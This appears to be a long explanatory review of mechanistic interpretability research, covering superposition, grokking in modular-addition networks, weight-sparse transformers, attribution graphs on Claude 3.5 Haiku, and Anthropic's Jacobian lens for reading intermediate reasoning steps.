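W is a matrix of weights that holds one direction for each feature, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of adjustable constants. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The loss was the squared difference between x and x′, with errors on more important features counting more.

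With five features and only two dimensions, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three when the features were almost always active. When the features were sparse, meaning usually zero, it represented more than two by letting their directions overlap, which a network without the ReLU never did.

The simplest case stores two features in one dimension, as h = x₁ − x₂. The network reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8, and the readings are 0.8 and 0, both correct. If x₂ is 0.5 instead, h is 0.3, and the readings are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are active on one input in 10,000, and the readings are wrong only on those inputs. A network that used the whole dimension for x₁ would miss x₂ on one input in 100.

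A large network has far more room, because random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles. The dot product of two unit vectors measures how much their directions overlap. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. In d dimensions, each entry of a random unit vector is about 1/√d in size, so the dot product of two such vectors adds d terms of about 1/d in size, with random signs. Most of this sum cancels, which leaves about √d × 1/d = 1/√d.

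For d = 4,096, the typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of 89 degrees. Even among a million random directions, the largest overlap between any two would be only about 0.11.

These small overlaps add up when many features are active together. If k other features are active at strength 1, they disturb the reading of a feature by about √k/64. Suppose there are a million features, and we count one as active when its reading exceeds 0.5. With 25 active features, the disturbance is about 0.08, and we practically never count an inactive feature as active. With 100, the disturbance is about 0.16, and we wrongly count about 700 inactive features as active.

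*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys more general results of this kind. For a fixed linear readout with guaranteed accuracy, the width a layer needs grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number. A layer can therefore store very many features if few of them are active together. If a decoder instead searches for the sparsest explanation of each vector, the width needed is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Networks also have to compute with the features they store, and for some families of tasks this takes more width than storing the results.

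An outside observer has a harder job than any of these decoders, because the observer doesn't know the directions. Shi and colleagues treat finding the directions as a separate problem, and point out that reconstructing the activations accurately doesn't prove that someone has found the right directions.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things isn't proof of superposition either. The features may be at right angles but not line up with the neurons, or the network may have had enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues describe small models in which the random starting weights happened to put several features on the same neuron and later training kept them there, so the feedback argument is right about the role of luck in these models.

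Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models, and Goodfire now argues that most neurons in trained transformers have one main function. If Goodfire is right, optimising for ability reduces legibility less than the toy models suggest.

Developers can also optimise for legibility directly. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding networks and cites progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, including its author's work on "circuit sparsity". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* discusses some sceptics' belief that quality and interpretability inherently conflict. The feedback argument holds even without an inherent conflict, as long as legibility takes extra effort or reduces performance and developers are paid for performance.

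### Many skills, most of them rare

Even if every part of a network were readable, there might be too many parts to explain. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues proposed that a language model's ability consists of many separate skills, each of which the model either has or lacks. Some skills, such as closing a bracket, are useful all the time, and most are useful very rarely. If we rank them by how often they are needed, the theory assumes that the frequency of skill number k is proportional to

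k^−(α+1)

A model first learns the skills it needs most often, and a larger model can learn more skills. Once a model has learned n skills, the loss from the skills it lacks is proportional to n^−α, the same form as the scaling laws for loss. The model learns each skill suddenly, but there are so many skills that its average loss falls smoothly.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the work needed for a full explanation. Assume that the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so that α is the 0.34 from DeepMind's original fit. If researchers explained the skills one by one, starting with the most frequently used, about 500 would cover 90% of the occasions on which the model uses a skill, but covering 99% would take about 440,000. They could therefore explain most everyday behaviour well and still know almost nothing about most of the model's skills, including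 those behind rare failures.

These numbers would be far too high if the skills share parts, since one explanation of a shared mechanism could cover thousands of skills. Yuan and colleagues' experiment with text functions is some evidence of such sharing, because their model had apparently learned something general about combining functions.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial dataset of many small logic problems, some much more common than others. The networks learned individual problems abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly. The researchers also sorted a real language model's predictions by the weights each one depended on, and found groups that looked like skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The loss thresholds that Du and colleagues later found also fit the idea that models learn some skills suddenly.

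But smooth scaling can have another cause. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) derives it from the overlaps between features. The typical overlap in a layer of width m is about 1/√m, and the error depends on its square, so the loss from well-represented features falls as 1/m. Doubling the width halves this part of the loss without the model learning any new skill. Shi and colleagues think the data support the link to real language models, but not the mechanism behind it. We therefore can't tell from a smooth loss curve how many skills a model has, or whether it has separate skills at all.

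Simon and colleagues expect theory to settle questions like this one. They think the obstacle is the complexity of training, not a lack of access to it. The theory they have in mind would predict averages and other coarse statistics, much as physics describes a gas without following each molecule. They leave the particular mechanisms inside a network to interpretability research, which they compare to biology.

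## Small networks that have been taken apart

Researchers have come closest to explaining a whole network when it is small and does only one job. In the best-known example, the job is modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number (the modulus) and keeping the remainder. On a clock, the modulus is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock.

### Addition modulo 113

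In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training. The network soon got all of these right but still did badly on the rest, so it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on the other sums rose steeply, to nearly 100%, only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

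From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network adds by rotation. It represents a number a as a point on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. In practice it stores the cosine and sine of the angle. The attention heads and neurons then add the angles of the two numbers with the usual trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

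sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A full turn of the circle leads back to the same point, so the network doesn't need to divide. Its last matrices use a third identity to give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is correct.

We can do 3 + 4 modulo 5 by hand. With k = 1, each unit is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees (cosine −0.809, sine −0.588) and 4 is at 288 degrees (cosine 0.309, sine −0.951). The identities give a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of 0.588 for the sum. That is the point at 144 degrees, or two units, so the answer is 2. The scores confirm this, and adding a second frequency makes the answer stand out more:

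| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With a modulus of 113, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is 0.008, compared with 2 for the correct answer. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

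### The evidence for the rotation algorithm

The weights contained signs of the algorithm. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the vectors for the input numbers, and the rest of the network used five of those six. The activity of 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these neurons with the formulas, the loss rose by 3% and the accuracy stayed the same.

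A harder test was to delete frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five made the loss much higher, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. The explanation therefore accounts for what the network does well, and the rest of the output was mostly noise. Four networks that started from different random weights used the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies.

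The researchers also used the explanation to study what happened before the sudden rise in accuracy. Throughout the training run, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did on its training sums without them. The network memorised its training sums until about pass 1,400. From then until pass 9,400, its loss on new sums hardly changed, but it kept improving with the five frequencies alone and getting worse without them, so it was already building the rotation circuit.

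Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers disappeared from the network and its loss on new sums suddenly fell. Weight decay, a part of training that keeps shrinking the weights, appears to have caused this. Rotation works with smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never generalised.

This is a clear case of smooth progress underneath a sudden ability, but it doesn't yet let anyone forecast one. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to measure because they had already analysed the finished network, and they had no method for predicting when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete. The theory correctly predicted a different effect, "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising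 if it continues training on too little data.

### Several algorithms for the same sums

A slightly different network can do the same sums in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a modulus of 59 and compared ordinary transformers with ones whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight. The ordinary ones added angles, as Nanda's had, a method Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. The others also placed the numbers on circles, but then averaged the two points, giving a point inside the circle.

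On a clock face, for example, the average of the points for 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the average of the points for 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, so the network has to treat these two opposite slices of the circle as the same answer, hence the name "Pizza". Unlike the Clock, this method cannot distinguish between pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on a circle. The points for 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do those for 2 and 8, although the sums are different. A Pizza network therefore uses several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When the researchers left one such network with a single circle, it got 33% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91%.

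The two algorithms also predict different scores. In a Pizza network, the correct answer's score should shrink as the two inputs get closer to opposite. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with equal attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula 75%. When they varied the mix of learned and equal attention, networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other at a certain proportion.

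Many networks used neither. Of the one-layer networks in these experiments that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% placed the numbers on circles. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of those unexplained. The share may differ for ordinary transformers, because the experiments deliberately varied the attention. Even on a task this simple, perfect accuracy is not enough to identify the algorithm.

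A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), describes the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one method, which it compares to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, for instance, any number from 0 to 14 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. In a network with modulus 59, a neuron with frequency 15 that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, since 59/15 is about 3.9. A group of such neurons gives something like the remainder after division by 4, and several groups together identify the answer. This more general description is correct for both kinds of network, but we need the detailed one to predict that a Pizza network has trouble with nearly opposite numbers.

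An analysis can also make a simple algorithm look complicated. Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed to use every frequency, so researchers thought their method was harder to interpret than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that they had been looking at the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and they repeat every four steps. To multiply 4 by 3, we can add their exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and 2⁵ is the same as 2¹, so the answer is 2. With the numbers sorted by exponent, the multiplication network used few frequencies and turned out to be adding exponents by rotation.

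Researchers agree less on why training finds such algorithms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes frequencies competing within each neuron, with the random starting weights determining which one wins. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work has not fully explained why training on these sums produces frequencies at all.

### Compact proofs

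People judged these explanations by several kinds of evidence, so they can disagree about how good an explanation is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues grade an explanation by using it to prove that a network has at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof that the accuracy is high.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy using a simple method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

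Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs proves its accuracy without an explanation of how it works. A shorter proof uses the network's structure. To show that the network gets 5, 9, 20, 7 right, it is enough to check simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 5, 5, 20, 7 and 9, 9, 20, 7. Even shorter proofs also use the finding that the network's attention to a number depends almost entirely on the number's size. Where the explanation is incomplete, the proof has to assume the worst case.

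| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention finding | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the explanation isn't exactly true, and a short proof has to allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues got better guarantees for networks whose attention fitted the simple description more closely. The method therefore measures both how simple an explanation is and how well it fits the network, as a score for explanations should. But people had to design the proofs, and the method works only for tasks where someone can formally define a correct answer.

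Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to using it on larger networks. If an explanation describes each layer to within 1% and we know nothing about how the errors combine, they could grow to more than 150% over 93 layers. In a real network they may largely cancel out, but a proof can't assume this without justification. Even in these one-layer networks, the worst-case error from combining a few approximated matrices was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

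### Transformers with most weights at zero

Developers can train a network to be easier to explain than an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

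The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an optimisation procedure deleted as many parts of the model as it could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 86%. The procedure deleted parts by fixing their activations at their average values. The circuits that remained had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss.

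The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and that extra opening brackets in a comment would inflate it. Both changes caused errors in the complete model, and the long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which the researchers hadn't taken apart.

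Not every circuit is this reliable. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, but found that the deletion procedure can create a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. The procedure even produced a circuit of about 30 parts for the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. In another test, the model had to choose between "him" and "her" in sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The full model usually chose correctly even when both people had the same gender. Many of the circuits instead picked the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, which works only when the genders differ, as they did in all the examples used to find the circuits.

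Drori blames the deletion procedure, not sparse training. Drori's form of deletion, which set activations to zero, was harsher than the one Gao and colleagues used. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because the researchers tested its predictions on the complete model.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. They deleted one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for where in the text the deletion mattered, and tested the rule on new text. By their strictest measure, a rule worked for 15% of the nonzero feed-forward weights they sampled in the OpenAI model, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training evidently helps, but most of the nonzero weights still had no working rule, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't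 explain what the weight contributes.

### The price of a readable network

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If the total number of weights is fixed, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

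One way around the inefficient training of sparse models is to use a sparse model to interpret an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, that model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) lists two ways forward, which are extracting circuits from existing models and training sparse models more efficiently.

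Others have tried to make existing models sparser. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that extra training can remove most attention connections without raising the pretraining loss, and that the resulting circuits are orders of magnitude smaller. But just deleting weights may not be enough. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that image models pruned after training had circuits with fewer weights only because the whole model had fewer.

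These small networks show that training can produce something people understand. Researchers can say what the main parts of Nanda's network compute and correctly predict the effect of removing them. It is harder to estimate how much work the same analysis would take for a large model. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. At that rate, the 440,000 skills in the earlier estimate for a language model would take 1,760 people one year, which a large company could afford.

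The estimate is probably far too low, because the circuits for harder tasks would be much larger and ordinary models are more tangled than sparse ones. Researchers have partly traced how a large language model adds numbers, but addition has a known answer and a short description. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

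## Partial maps of large models as they reason

A large language model has too many weights to study one at a time. Researchers instead train a second network that approximates some of the model's activations, using parts that are easier to label, and study the model through it. Ideally, each part of the second network corresponds to one feature, such as "this text is about Texas", even if the model spreads that feature over many neurons.

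### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The simplest such network is a sparse autoencoder. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector x of one layer at every token. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers f, then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(Ax + b)

x′ = Df + c

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and each column of the matrix D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts A, D and the constants b and c to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over all the recorded vectors:

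‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The left term is the reconstruction error, and the right term is a penalty for active features, weighted by λ. Training also keeps the columns of D at length 1, because otherwise shrinking f and enlarging D would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Suppose x is (3, 4), and D contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild x exactly from the first two directions, with strengths of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with a strength of 5. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single direction, so training favours the single direction. The penalty also causes a small error. If λ is 0.1, the total loss is lowest at a strength of 4.95 rather than 5, so the rebuilt x is slightly too short.

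Nobody chooses the features in advance. Researchers label them afterwards, mostly by reading the texts in which each one is active.

A sparse autoencoder describes a vector but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has almost the same design, but it predicts the output of a feed-forward block from the block's input. Researchers can therefore put it in the block's place and follow the computation from feature to feature.

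*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Anthropic uses, a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that separate transcoders for each layer would tend to rediscover the same feature, making a single signal look like several. Anthropic also changed the penalty so that it levels off for strong features, which means it roughly counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths.

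Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method on an 18-layer research model, replacing all its feed-forward blocks with transcoder features. The most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. This figure would have been higher if they had included the easiest tokens, but it also reflects small errors in early layers that build up in later ones.

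### How an attribution graph works

To study one prompt, the researchers adjust the imitation so that it reproduces the original exactly. They add the transcoder's errors as "error nodes" and hold the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each position) at their values from the original run. These changes guarantee that the outputs match, so the match is no evidence that the two networks work in the same way.

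With attention fixed, the input to each feature is simply a sum of contributions from tokens, error nodes and earlier features. Feature s contributes this much to feature t:

contribution = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 1.5, it contributes 3 to the input of "Texas". If everything else contributes −1, the total input is 2. An attribution graph shows all these contributions as arrows, from the tokens of the prompt to one output token.

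The full graph is too large to read. About 100 features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning the nodes that matter least for the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group related features by hand.

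A graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a group of features in the original, for example by reversing the sign of their activations, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Some of these checks are easy to pass because Anthropic's way of applying the change guarantees that certain effects in earlier layers match the graph. The researchers also usually reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Changes in the model's output are better evidence.

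### Three cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between the two cities or found the state first, and the graph showed both. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin", and there was also a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

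When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The direct path from "Dallas" was still there, so the two-step path was strong enough in this case to determine the answer.

The second case is the sum 36 + 59. One path in the graph estimates the result at around 92. Another computes the last digit, 5, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

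The model needs an intermediate feature, something like a lookup table, because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's input is the sum of one part that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. Its input for 1 + 4 plus its input for 2 + 3 therefore equals its input for 1 + 3 plus its input for 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not sum to 5.

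Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as it should if a separate path computes it. The 8 could be explained as the last digit of 9 + 9, but by the same logic suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, for 6 + 6, and it gave 91. The graph correctly predicted which digit would change, but not its new value.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model predicts the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is further evidence that a model's skills can share parts.

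In the third case, the model had to continue a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the new line, although a model that predicts one token at a time might not choose a rhyme until the end of the line.

In the carrot poem, suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a different line, which ended in "habit". The same kind of change had an effect only at that position. Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the new line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder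 may have lacked the right features.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter and cover only a small part of what the model computes on those prompts. They show that such mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how common those mechanisms are.

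The graphs' largest omission is attention. They show what information moves between positions, but not why it moves, because the attention patterns are held fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because a feature had marked B as the correct option. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

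Error nodes leave another gap, because nobody can interpret them. One request for malware was written with scrambled capitalization, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the model's refusal. Graphs also omit inactive features, though a model's behaviour can depend on one feature suppressing another. Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer, and names that appeared often in its training data switch them off.

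Even the features in a graph may be hard to label. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature. No feature was active on all twelve, and larger transcoders split such concepts into even narrower ones. In the addition study, the researchers mislabelled several features at first. They noticed only because they could check each feature on every possible sum, which nobody can do for a feature such as one for refusing a request.

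In more systematic tests of the graphs, the predicted effects of a change were reasonably accurate a few layers later but much less accurate many layers later. Long chains of steps are therefore harder to verify than short ones.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's newer method reads the model's middle layers as lists of words, without needing a transcoder. An older technique, the logit lens, does this by taking the vector from a middle layer and applying the matrix that normally turns the final vector into token scores. This works fairly well in late layers, but the result is often meaningless in earlier ones because the model may represent the same content in different directions there.

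Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, corrects for this with a translation matrix J for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

Here h is the vector at the middle layer, h_final is the vector at the last layer, and U is the matrix that produces token scores. The derivative, called a Jacobian, measures how much each number in h_final changes when a number in h changes slightly. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts, and over the current position and all later ones. If moving h one unit in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one context and by 1 in another, the average effect is 2. The lens therefore lists the words that a vector tends to promote across contexts, either as the next word or later in the text.

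Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction and left the rest of the vector alone, the answer changed to "6".

They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, each time swapping the unspoken link for a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the link took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model represents the link before it computes the answer, and that swapping the link doesn't work just because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for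 "8".

The lens can also follow a longer calculation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top reading in Opus 4.5 was 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. In a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the lens reading at the start of the second line was "fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the couplet's ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". This result, from a different method, supports the finding about rhymes in the older Haiku model.

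However, the lens shows only part of the computation. The directions it reads account for at most about 10% of the variation in the activations. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction in its activations with the "French" one. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it evidently had other information about the language that the swap didn't change.

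Anthropic's researchers interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which uses the directions in the lens, and automatic processing, which doesn't. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. The researchers admit that they can't predict which tasks will depend on the lens directions.

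Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division to the one between conscious and unconscious processing in the brain. The experimental results don't depend on the comparison, and *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the method finds something significant whether or not the analogy holds. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) wrote commentaries at Anthropic's invitation, and Neel Nanda's includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model. But in *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, the older logit lens did better than the J-lens at nearly every layer of two small models from 2019, so the correction doesn't help every model.

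The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts are related, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" leaves the connection between them unclear. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise.

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original gives every position in the text equal weight, even those that contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts the activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights. These weights mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. The J++ lens also filters out spurious words and uses a technique from another variant, the R-lens. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the R-lens treats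 some of the model's scaling factors as constants when computing derivatives, which makes early layers easier to read. The result is still one matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor, but they present this as an informal update, not a finished paper.

### Backtracking and self-checking

Models trained by reinforcement learning often interrupt their written reasoning to check a result or try another approach. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, January 2026) describes several studies that found directions in the activations for these behaviours. Adding one of these directions to the activations, or subtracting it, changes how often the model reflects or backtracks.

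Some of the directions seem to exist before a model is trained to reason. According to the survey, Ward and others found directions for backtracking in base models, and Venhoff and others argue that base models already have the basic reasoning skills and that later training teaches them when to use each one. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that base models can solve many of the same problems as reasoning models if they get enough attempts. Training could still add new abilities, because a model can have a direction that triggers backtracking without having the skill to find a better approach.

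Self-checking may also contribute less than it appears to. Other studies in the survey found that some layers contain information about whether an answer is correct, and that this information is closely related to when the model reflects. But Kang and others found that reflection mostly confirms the first answer. Training on reflective text still helped, because it made the first answer more accurate.

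This research explains what starts a behaviour better than what happens during it. If researchers can make a model write "wait" by adding a vector, they know something about when it checks its work, but not about how it finds mistakes.

### Why a model may know two facts and not combine them

The other survey from January 2026, *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), covers reasoning that a model does without writing it down. In the studies it describes, early layers usually identify the link between two facts, such as Texas in the Dallas question, and later layers use it to look up the second fact. Sometimes the link appears too late for the remaining layers to do this. Researchers could correct some of these failures by copying the late activation back into an earlier layer and rerunning the network from there.

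Some apparent two-step reasoning is a shortcut. A model that has often seen "Dallas" near "Austin" may answer correctly without representing Texas. In one study in the survey, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed questions that allowed such shortcuts.

In August 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ruled out shortcuts by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*). The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step questions. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if it had already seen the second fact used as the second step of another question. If it had seen that fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance however long it trained.

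Zhang and colleagues, who used abstract symbols rather than cities, traced this to a division of labour between layers. When the model is given "Texas, capital" as a single fact, the lower layers find "Austin" and the upper layers pass it on to the output. In the Dallas question, the lower layers find "Texas", so the upper layers would have to look up the capital. They have never learned to do this for this fact, which is stored only in the earlier layers.

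Several tests support this explanation. For single facts, a simple linear formula predicted the final layer's vector almost perfectly from the vector at layer five, so the upper layers did little more than pass on the answer. The formula fitted two-step questions much less well. Training the upper layers directly on the single facts, in the form of activations, substantially improved the failing cases. A different design also improved them substantially. It runs the same four layers twice, so the second pass can use whatever the first has learned.

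Written reasoning should help for a similar reason, because once the model has written "Texas", the lower layers can look up its capital.

Real models have more layers and far more varied training, so they may store the same fact in several places. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how four pretrained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters solve logic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model is told that A is true, B is false and C is defined as "not A or not B", and is asked for the value of C. In all four models, the facts mattered most in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the question in late ones. This order stayed the same when the researchers put the formula before the facts.

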